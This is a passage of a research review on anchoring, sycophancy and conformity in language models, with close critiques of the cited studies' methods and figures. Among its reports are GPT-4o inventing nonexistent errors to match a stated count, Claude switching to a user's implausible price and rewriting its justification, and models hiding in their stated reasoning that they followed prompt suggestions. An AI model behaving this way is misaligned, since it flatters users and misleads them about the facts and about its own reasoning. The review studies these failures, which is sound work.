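These experiments compare a model's outputs, but researchers can also look for the anchor's influence inside open-weight models. A model splits its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called *activations*. A series of layers then updates these activations. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. After the final layer, the last token's activations determine the next token.

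*Activation patching* identifies which activations an answer depends on by moving them from one run of the model to another. Huang and colleagues used three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to selected tokens, such as the anchor, which changes the probabilities of the possible answers.
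3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean activation of one token at one layer.

If the probabilities in the third run move back toward those of the clean run, the restored activation carried information the answer depended on. Repeating this for each selected token and layer shows where that information is.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on ten questions that had already produced anchoring. In the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but generally no more than the words naming the quantity to be estimated. The model's own first answer of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered, which is some evidence that the model wasn't just keeping its estimate consistent with that answer.

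Restoring the anchor's activations had an effect only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, and connect it with the early stage in which a model combines tokens into larger units of meaning. But the result would be the same if attention copied the number to later tokens in the early layers and those copies shaped the estimate in much higher layers, because restoring the original token's activations there would change nothing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the model picks up the number than of where the number changes the answer.

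Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, followed the signal further, in two Llama and two Qwen models. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. Each prompt with a slot machine number had a matching control in which a string of Xs replaced the number. The quantity they traced was

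gap = model's score for the correct option − model's score for the anchor option

Anchors reduced this gap in all four models. To find the parts responsible, Owusu and colleagues ranked the model's components and the connections between them by their estimated effect on the gap. They then checked the ranking by giving the top-ranked parts their activations from the control run and all other parts their activations from the anchored run. If the top-ranked parts produce the effect, the gap should return to its control value.

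Connections did much better than components. On a measure that averages recovery over selections of different sizes, where 1 is best, the best method for connections scored between 0.915 and 0.971, while the corresponding method for components scored between 0.602 and 0.714. Some of this advantage is expected, because connections are smaller units and can be selected more precisely. Still, the gap suggests that no small set of "anchoring components" is responsible for the effect.

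Low and high anchors acted through many of the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for one were also in the top 5% for the other, and connections selected using low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Llama's important connections were in earlier layers, while Qwen's were in the middle and later ones, so Huang and colleagues' finding about early layers may be partly specific to Llama.

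Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. With low anchors, keeping the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the gap. When Owusu and colleagues instead kept the connections that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version, the base model recovered 29%. A fix aimed at particular connections might therefore stop working after further training.

The multiple-choice format limits what these maps can show. The anchor is always one of the options, so some of the pathway might just match a number in the prompt with the same number in the list. The effect also depends on how many options there are. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's estimates moved in the expected direction under both anchors on 66% of the questions with nine options but only 2% with two, where its average estimate moved away from the anchor. Owusu and colleagues chose nine options partly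 for this reason, and they don't claim to have found a complete circuit for anchoring in free answers.

A different technique measures how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer, without examining the model's internals. *Anchors in the Machine* divides its prompts into four parts: an opening scene, the anchor, the "higher or lower" comparison and the final question. It calculates the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% for each of the 16 combinations of these parts. The anchor's contribution, called its *Banzhaf value*, is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each combination of the other three parts.

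These contributions often didn't match how the estimates moved. With gpt-neo-125M, high anchors usually raised the estimate, yet the anchor's average contribution was usually lower with high anchors than with low ones. This may be because the average counts all 101 answers equally. Suppose a high anchor adds 1 to the log-probabilities of the 11 answers nearest to it and subtracts 0.5 from the other 90. The average change is (11 − 45) ÷ 101, or about −0.34, even though an estimate that started below the anchor could rise toward it. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the anchor causing the shift, and the paper doesn't present its contributions as an account of the model's internal mechanism.

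### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that training can never fully remove anchoring from models that process text in order. Such a model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so an anchor placed before a question can affect how the model processes the question. Attention weights are never negative, and some must be positive. Wu and colleagues therefore write the activation at the question as the value it would have had without the anchor, plus a contribution from the anchor. They then approximate the rest of the model as linear and conclude that the answer must contain a minimum amount of information about the anchor:

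information in the answer ≥ sum over layers of (attention to the anchor × information in the anchor's activations) > 0

The calculation for a typical model assumes 32 layers, an average attention of 0.05 and 2 nats (units of information) in the anchor's activations. This gives a minimum of 32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats, enough to tell apart about 25 equally likely anchors.

The proof fails because a model can receive information without using it. Later layers can cancel the anchor's contribution or ignore it. A model that always answered 7 could satisfy both assumptions behind the theorem, yet its answers would contain no information about the anchor. Later processing can't add information about the anchor, so the amount attention picks up is an upper bound on the amount that reaches the answer, but the theorem needs a lower bound.

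The minimum is also impossibly large for a standard experiment. With one high and one low anchor, an answer can contain at most 0.69 nats of information about which anchor was in the prompt. Wu and colleagues describe 3.2 nats as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the formula would still fail with a smaller figure for the anchor's information. Since 32 × 0.05 is 1.6, the answer would have to contain 1.6 times as much information about the anchor as the anchor's own activations do.

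Even a valid minimum would not establish anchoring. Wu and colleagues define anchoring bias as movement toward the anchor, but an answer that moved away from the anchor would also contain information about it. The argument also depends little on the model processing text in order, since a model that read in both directions would have access to the anchor too.

Their experiments are more useful than the theorem. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, 200 anchoring trials each and placed the anchor in different sentences of an eight-sentence context. Anchors had less effect the later they appeared, and an exponential curve fitted the decline well (R² = 0.89). This is evidence that position matters, but a habit learned in training could produce the same curve.

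Wu and colleagues also tested 289 people, who anchored more strongly when the anchor came before the background information than after it. The researchers report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But their group averages of 0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, give a difference of about 0.79 standard deviations, well above that range.

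Bose's median index of 0 for known facts is hard to reconcile with any large minimum influence. It doesn't rule out a very small one, because a printed answer can stay the same while its probability shifts slightly. But an influence that small would rarely matter to someone using the estimate.

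## Prior scores, suggested answers and the model's own first answer

A prior judgement about the same question usually deserves some weight, unlike a slot machine result, because whoever made it may have known something the model doesn't. It might be a score from an earlier grader, a price proposed by the user's manager, or the model's own earlier answer. In most of the experiments below, the researchers made the judgement up, which lets them check whether a model follows it even when it is worthless.

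### Scores from an earlier grader

Companies and researchers often use language models as *judges* to grade text, including text that other models wrote. If a text fails, the system may revise it and send it back to the judge with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score affects the new one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of competent but unexceptional quality, and eight other models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt came in three versions:

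- no history
- a notice that the text was a revision
- the notice plus an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99

The text was the same in all three, so a judge that graded only the text would give the same average score each time. The table compares the full history with no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
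|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score was entirely below zero. Because there were only 20 texts, the size of the change is much less certain than its direction; Claude Sonnet 4.5's interval, for example, runs from −1.14 to −0.25. Llama-3.3-70B's drop of 0.025 is too small to matter in practice.

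These drops don't show that the judges anchored on the number, because the full history also adds an attempt number and every prior score was below the pass mark. A judge might mark a text down because it seems to have failed already, whether the prior score was 1.2 or 3.8. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating these explanations would take a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. Testing prior scores above the text's usual score would also help, since anchoring should then raise the new score.

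If the value of the prior score matters, a lower one should produce a lower new score. Two small follow-ups with GPT-4.1, each on a single text, seem to give conflicting results. In one, on a piece of creative writing, the average score fell from 5.00 with no history to 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full history. In the other, prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 all had the same effect on the probability that the new score began with a 4. But that probability was almost 100% for all of them, which left no room for differences, and it wouldn't change if the score fell from 4.5 to 4.2.

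On a summary, GPT-4.1's new score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. Here the size of the drop fits ordinary anchoring quite well. The summary scored 4.245 with no history and averaged 3.82 with a prior score. The four prior scores averaged 2.475, so a weighted average that puts 0.267 on the prior score would give 3.77. This is only one text, though. The main experiment drew its prior scores at random, so its roughly 64,000 calls with a full history could test this much better, but the paper calculates slopes only in the follow-ups.

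Kapetanovic and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence that the content of a prior judgement matters. It used 441 business messages that people had sorted into three categories, including compliant and prohibited. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when the prompt included no history, 23.0% when it included the revision notice, and 11.3% when it included the older model's wrong label.

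For the other 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Nearly all the extra errors used that label, whose share of the answers rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The other wrong label's share rose only from 12.3% to 12.8%. If the earlier verdict had only made GPT-4.1 more erratic, the extra errors should have been spread over both wrong labels.

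### Being told how many errors to find

The effect of a number can be much larger when the prompt states it as a fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. The anchoring index is the difference between a model's reported counts under the two prompts, divided by the four-error difference between the claims. It was 0.94 for GPT-4o, 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.4, but only 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

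When the prompt gave no count, GPT-5.4 usually reported too many errors, by an average of 7.3. When the prompt overstated the number by two, it reported exactly the stated number for all 123 passages, so the inflated count lowered its total. GPT-4o sometimes reached the stated number by inventing errors. In one passage with four real errors, it found only one ("theirselves") when given no count. When given a count of six, it reported the same error plus five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

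Even a correct count did little to help the models find the right errors. In a version of the test with 83 passages, supplying the true count raised a score for the number of errors by 0.22 on average, but a score for the corrections by only 0.04 (both scores run from 0 to 1).

I would expect high indices here even from a model with no tendency to anchor, since the prompt asserts a number of errors and then tells the model to find them.

 

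Yang similarly notes that the design doesn't separate anchoring from following instructions or copying the number. The low Gemini indices are also hard to interpret. Both Gemini models reported at least two errors too few on average even without a count, so a general tendency to underreport errors may have hidden some of the effect.

### A user's suggestion

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that assistants trained on human feedback leaned toward a user's stated view and often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models often followed an answer suggested in the prompt but rarely mentioned the suggestion in their written reasoning. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a simulated patient's wrong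 self-diagnosis lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, what to charge for a premium T-shirt, a question with no single right answer. The prompt gave the cost of making one ($12), the target profit margin and competitors' price ranges. Without a suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 from Claude and $58 from GPT. In the other conditions, the prompt included a suggested price attributed to one of seven sources, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey.

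The average price changes in the paper give a rough anchoring index for each source. The low and high anchors are the suggestions about 20% below and above each model's median ($52 and $78 for Claude, $47 and $70 for GPT). The last two columns show how often the model switched to exactly the suggested price in a separate test, where it first gave its own price and then received the low suggestion in a follow-up message.

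| Source of the suggestion | Index, Claude | Index, GPT | Switched after follow-up, Claude | Switched after follow-up, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.52 | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 | 99.4% | 6.7% |
| Consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 | 99.7% | 31.5% |
| Manager | 0.47 | 0.78 | 99.8% | 33.2% |
| "A previous analysis" | 0.58 | 0.80 | 99.6% | 35.3% |
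| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 | 100.0% | 63.0% |

When the suggestion was in the first prompt, both models gave the least weight to the intern and the most to McKinsey. But Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that Claude weighs the source's credibility, while GPT responds mainly to the suggested price once it differs from GPT's own. GPT's results only partly fit this. The $70 suggestion raised its average price by $11 to $12 whatever the source, but the $47 suggestion lowered it by $0.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.60 when it came from McKinsey.

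Both models gave little weight to absurd prices. Suggestions of $10 and $1,000 moved Claude's average by less than $1 and GPT's by a little over $5. Giving more weight to plausible prices and credible sources is roughly what a sensible adviser would do, so these results alone don't show that either model was wrong to change its answers.

The models' responses to follow-up messages are harder to defend. The first message read "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then restated the suggestion and its source. Claude switched almost every time, even when the suggestion came from an intern. GPT switched much less often, and its rate still depended on the source. If the model didn't switch, it received up to four more messages, each more assertive. Claude adopted a suggestion of $160, far above the $40 to $95 range for this kind of shirt, in 13% of conversations after one message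 and 83% after all five, while GPT never adopted it.

Claude also changed its reasons to fit the new price. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 for the shirt, as a competitive price for a premium basic. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and called the shirt a luxury product.

Every follow-up included a price as well as the words "Are you sure?", so not all of this can be attributed to the question. The follow-up also introduced the suggestion with "In fact", which sounds more like a correction than the "Please also note that" used in the first-prompt version. Asking only "Are you sure?" would show how much the challenge contributes.

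It is unclear whether the follow-up persuaded GPT more than a suggestion in the first prompt did. GPT matched the $70 suggestion exactly in 32% of cases after one follow-up, compared with 7% when the suggestion was in the first prompt. But GPT often settled near a suggestion without matching it. It came within $2 of $70 in 85% of cases when the suggestion was in the first prompt, and in only about 69% of conversations after up to five follow-ups. Having already given a price may have made GPT harder to persuade.

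### The model's own first answer

To test whether a model favours its own earlier answer, researchers need a comparison in which the model can't see that answer. They can easily arrange this by editing the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did so in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google.

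Gemma first chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second message then reported the answer and accuracy (50% to 100%) of another model, which didn't actually exist, and Gemma gave a final answer. The researchers left Gemma's first answer in the conversation in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. When its first answer was visible and the adviser's answer was blanked out, Gemma never changed its answer.

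Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for this persistence. When they planted a wrong answer to a very easy question in Gemma's earlier reply, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. Seeing the first answer made little difference, however, when the prompt attributed it to a different model. Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An ordinary anchor should have had some effect whoever supplied it, so this looks more like a bias towards consistency with Gemma's own answers.

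*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that six open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. With two options, the rules of probability determine how much confidence should survive it. If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, then

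confidence after disagreement = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Gemma's confidence should fall to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far too readily. The prompt pointed out that an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, but Gemma still switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. On average, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as the formula warrants, while agreement changed it by about the right amount. In the example above, a change 2.58 times as large as the formula warrants would lower Gemma's confidence from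 80% to about 37%, and it would switch.

The two biases can operate at once, so the same model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. On average, seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, while disagreement lowered it by about 48. When nobody disagrees, seeing its answer makes the model more confident even though it has learned nothing new. Disagreement usually has the larger effect, but seeing its answer still leads the model to keep it in many cases. Even with its answer visible, Gemma gave disagreement about twice the weight it deserved, after the researchers accounted for the boost from seeing that answer.

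Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. But they point out that sycophancy alone should also make a model overreact to agreement, and Gemma didn't. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also changed their first answers less often when they could see those answers.

Models can also fail to revise an answer when the new information is a fact rather than someone's opinion. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules about things with made-up names, so the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. They then revealed further facts one at a time, including exceptions to the rules, and asked after each one whether a conclusion still followed.

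In the tests with general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first prediction in 43% of the cases where the correct answer had changed. Qwen3-32B did so in 48% of them with its reasoning mode off and in 3% with it on. GPT-5.1's rate was much lower, at 5%, on problems about properties that categories inherit from broader categories.

Some models correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but still gave the wrong answer about the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of such facts correctly but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time.

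These rates don't distinguish anchoring on an earlier answer from poor reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues had no condition that hid the model's previous answers, and a model that couldn't work out what an exception implied would keep its old answer even without anchoring. Qwen3-32B's improvement with reasoning turned on fits either explanation.

The form of the new information may explain why models kept their answers in DERELAB but readily gave them up in the other experiments. Cohen and Hage-Youssef's follow-up and Kumaran and colleagues' adviser both supplied a replacement answer, which the model only had to repeat. In DERELAB, the model had to work out that its old answer no longer held. Presenting the same correction once as a bare fact and once as another participant's answer would test this explanation.

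## How often models follow a wrong majority

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, a single invented adviser could often make Gemma change its answer. Conformity experiments replace the adviser with a group of peers who all give the same wrong answer, as Asch's actors did.

Researchers ask each question once without the peers and once with them, in separate conversations. The second time, the model can't see its first answer, so a report that a model "abandoned" an answer means only that the two answers differ. Gemma changed its answer much more readily when it couldn't see the first one, so these experiments probably find higher rates of switching than would occur in a conversation where the model had already answered.

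### Choices that change the rate

The measured conformity rate depends on which switches researchers count and which questions they include. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right on its own. After seeing its peers give a wrong answer, it switches to that answer on 15 of those 60 questions and to a different wrong answer on another 3. The conformity rate is 15 ÷ 60 = 25% if only switches to the peers' answer count, 18 ÷ 60 = 30% if switches to any wrong answer count, and 15 ÷ 100 = 15% if switches to the peers' answer are divided by all the questions.

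The number of wrong peers also matters. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. One wrong peer reversed 11.2% of the models' correct answers, and four reversed 22.8%.

Letting a model reason before it answers can make it follow a wrong majority less often. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven wrong peers on nine sets of questions. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when they had to answer at once and 6.7% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Without reasoning, one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Excluding Llama-3.2-3B lowers the average without reasoning from 13.3% to about 10.8%.

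Difficulty matters too, because a model is more likely to follow its peers on questions it finds hard.

### Agreement and certainty

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a longer prompt full of other people's answers can confuse a model even when those people don't agree with each other. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma2, with seven to nine billion parameters each. They told each model that it was the last of two to ten participants, so it saw between one and nine answers before its turn.

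In the main condition, all the peers gave the same wrong answer. In a control condition, each peer's wrong answer was chosen at random, so there was no majority to follow. Adding peers clearly lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3 on MMLU in the main condition but made little difference in the control. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the peers' agreement.

Zhu and colleagues used four sets of factual questions and two of opinion questions. They counted a factual question only if the model had first answered it correctly, because a wrong answer could be a false fact the model had learned or a guess. They counted every opinion question and had the peers take a different position from the model's. Llama-3 adopted the peers' answer more often as the group grew, on all six sets. On PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, it gave up each of its correct answers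 at one or more group sizes.

The opinion results show that a model's stated opinion can depend on who appears to have spoken before it. They don't measure accuracy, because those questions have no correct answers.

Models tended to keep the answers they were more certain of. Zhu and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into those on which a model never conformed, whatever the group size, and those on which it conformed at least once. The models had been more confident in their original answers to the first set (p < 0.001). Zhu and colleagues found a similar result on PopQA, where they measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer. Owusu and Feldman likewise found that anchors moved a model less when it was more certain.

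Instruction-tuned models conformed less than base models in all four families. The difference was large for Llama-3 and Gemma2 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, which rarely conformed to begin with. This is evidence against the idea that models follow a group mainly because human feedback has trained them to be agreeable, since base models had no such training. A base model may instead be continuing the pattern of identical answers in its prompt.

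### Peers with a track record

People trust a group more if it has been right before. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built this into BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 kinds of reasoning and language task. The model answers after six peers with names such as Mary and John. There are five versions of the test, which the paper calls protocols:

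- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** all six peers give the right answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** all six give the same wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the peers answer earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the last one.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer to the last one.

The prompt never says which of the earlier answers were right. For Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt, the formula is

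conformity rate = initially correct answers that become wrong ÷ initially correct answers

The name is misleading for Doubt, where the peers' final answer is correct. A model scores highly there by dropping a correct answer that all six peers share, which is closer to distrust than to conformity.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, six right peers | Accuracy, six wrong peers | Conformity rate, Wrong Guidance | Conformity rate, Trust | Conformity rate, Doubt |
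|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2% | 90.0% | 11.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% | 95.1% | 78.7% | 27.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.0% | 46.2% | 52.5% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 55.4% | 85.1% | 24.1% | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 62.4% | 90.4% | 26.7% | 60.9% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-27B | 62.4% | 86.4% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
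| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1% | 45.4% | 73.7% | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 65.6% | 70.1% | 63.4% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 67.9% | 77.7% | 57.3% | 21.0% | 32.8% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.1% | 85.2% | 51.6% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 84.9% | 56.8% | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.1% | 75.1% | 71.6% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

When six peers with no track record gave a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 lost 83.1% of its correct answers and GPT-4o lost 24.4%. In the Trust condition, where the peers had a good track record, the rate rose to 37.9% for GPT-4o and from 14.7% to 44.4% for Llama3-70B. It fell for several other models, including both Gemma2 models.

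A low rate doesn't always mean that a model's answers are independent of its peers'. Llama3.1-70B has the lowest rate under Wrong Guidance, at 9.2%, but it was apparently avoiding its peers' answers, since its accuracy rose when they were wrong and fell when they were right. On a task that asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, it got 57.7% of the questions right alone, 96.7% when all six peers were wrong and 8.3% when all six were right.

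Across the whole benchmark, Llama3.1-70B dropped about 36% of its correct answers when all its peers agreed with it, compared with 9.2% when they all disagreed. The 36% follows from the published figures. The model's accuracy was originally 64.1%, but fell to 45.4% with six right peers. With those peers, it corrected 12.0% of its wrong answers, which added about 4.3 percentage points to its accuracy, so the other 41.1 points must have come from questions it had already got right.

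BenchForm's rates also include changes that have nothing to do with the group, because any wrong answer counts. Llama3.1-8B lost 35.3% of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance, yet its overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, so almost as many wrong answers must have become right. Some of these changes may be contrarian and others random. Weng and colleagues ran the GPT models at a setting that allows some randomness, and they don't report how many answers change when a model answers the same questions alone twice.

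The study also varied the size of the majority. Under Doubt, where the majority had been wrong earlier but gave the right final answer, the rate at which Llama3-70B rejected that answer fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six to three. The peers who left the majority had been right earlier and were now wrong. Llama3-70B therefore rejected a correct answer less often when fewer of the peers giving it had a bad record, which is different from Asch's finding that smaller majorities are less persuasive.

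GPT-4o's result under Trust is better evidence about wrong majorities. Its conformity rate fell from 37.9% to 17.3% as the majority shrank from six to three. Qwen2-72B was an exception, and its rate under Trust rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six peers broke away. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse. Another possibility is that the model discounted this dissenter's answer, which was right but came after wrong answers to the earlier questions. With no history, the size of the majority affected Qwen2-72B's rate but hardly changed Llama3-70B's.

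### How many of the lost answers were guesses

A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. If it then switches to an answer that four peers agree on, it hasn't given up any knowledge, and following them may be sensible. Lucky guesses affect every study that starts from a model's correct answers, and Hussain and Nielbo tried to correct for them.

The study covered 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt said that four other AI assistants had answered the question, and listed four responses, each plainly stating the same wrong answer. Every model except gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons, had to answer immediately without reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and SimpleQA (questions that ask for short facts and offer no options). A model counted as conforming only if it switched to the assistants'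 answer.

| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Range across models, four wrong peers | 1.8–83.7% | 10.1–97.6% | 43.8–93.1% |

When a model abandoned a correct answer, it usually switched to the one its peers had given. It did so in 83.6% of cases on MMLU and 89.4% on GPQA, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would match the peers a third of the time. On SimpleQA, it replaced 87.9% of the abandoned answers with an exact copy of the peers' answer.

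Rates differ greatly between models. On MMLU, four of the 23 models had rates above 56%, while the other 19 averaged 14%. A model's rate on one test is also a poor predictor of its rate on a different kind of test. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8% of its correct answers on MMLU but 63.0% on SimpleQA.

To see how much luck could contribute, suppose a model guesses at random among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer. For every lucky guess, there should be about three unlucky ones, so

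share of correct answers that are lucky = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (3 × accuracy)

The models averaged 36.9% accuracy on GPQA, so 57% (0.631 ÷ 1.107) of the "correct" answers in that pool could have been guesses. On MMLU, where the models did much better, the share is about 12%.

Hussain and Nielbo then separated out the correct answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer, because they thought the model was more likely to know these. Four wrong peers reversed 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. For the remaining correct answers, the rates were 73.4% and 84.0%.

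This correction probably removes too many answers. It excludes any answer that a single peer could change, including weakly held answers that were not guesses, so the remaining answers are unusually firm. It also keeps guesses that happened not to change in response to one peer.

A rough lower limit for MMLU doesn't depend on this filter. If the model switched to the four peers' answer on every lucky guess, which made up 12% of the pool, that would still leave 10.8 of the 22.8 percentage points unexplained. Those would have to come from the 88% of answers that the model knew, so it must have abandoned at least about 12% of its known answers. The same calculation gives no lower limit for GPQA, because guesses could account for the entire 54.8%. The MMLU result is therefore stronger evidence that models abandon answers they know, even though the GPQA rate is more than twice as high.

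Luck can't explain much of the SimpleQA result, since a model is unlikely to guess an obscure name or date without answer options. But the models answered only 9.4% of these questions correctly, so the 71.0% applies to a small set of facts that they could recall but had no way to check.

### Wrong answers that are nearly right

Asking each question once can miss a change in how strongly a model prefers an answer. If a model would choose "dread" 95% of the time alone and 60% of the time with peers, it will most likely choose "dread" in both tests and appear unaffected. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking a few questions many times. They tested six recent commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word:

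1. The model filled in the blank 100 times. Any word it used at least five times was a preferred word.
2. Another model supplied words that the first had never used, with meanings close to, partly similar to or very different from its most frequent word.
3. The model chose between two of these words 100 times, with two unsuitable words as additional options.
4. It did this again after seeing one, two, five or ten peers, who all gave whichever word of the pair it had chosen less often alone.

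The *conformity shift* is the change in how often the model chose the peers' word, in percentage points. The table shows the average shift with ten peers for word pairs that included the model's most frequent word. The last column gives the number of questions with a statistically significant increase for at least one group size.

| Other word in the pair | Average shift, ten peers | Questions with a significant increase |
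|---|---|---|
| Another preferred word | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Unused, close in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Unused, partly similar | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Unused, very different | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

One sentence was about how a student felt on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. With no peers, GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread". When peers said "anxiety", it chose that word 22% of the time with one peer, 66% with two, 96% with five and 68% with ten. It never followed peers who said "excitement", however many there were.

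Larger groups often added little, though the drop from 96% to 68% was not typical. For preferred words, the average shift was 22 points with one peer and 49 with ten, and most of that increase came by the fifth peer. Asch's results also levelled off, at about three opponents. Across models, the shift for preferred words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Following the peers was rarely a mistake in this experiment. "Anxiety" fits the sentence about as well as "dread", and a model with no strong reason to prefer either can reasonably go along with the group. Only the very different words were usually bad answers, and the models hardly moved toward them. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare a shift toward a word the model had never used to normative influence, though they don't claim that models feel social pressure. If the models were drawn to agreement for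 its own sake, they should have shifted toward the very different words as well, so all the results look more like informational influence.

### Doctors who all make the same mistake

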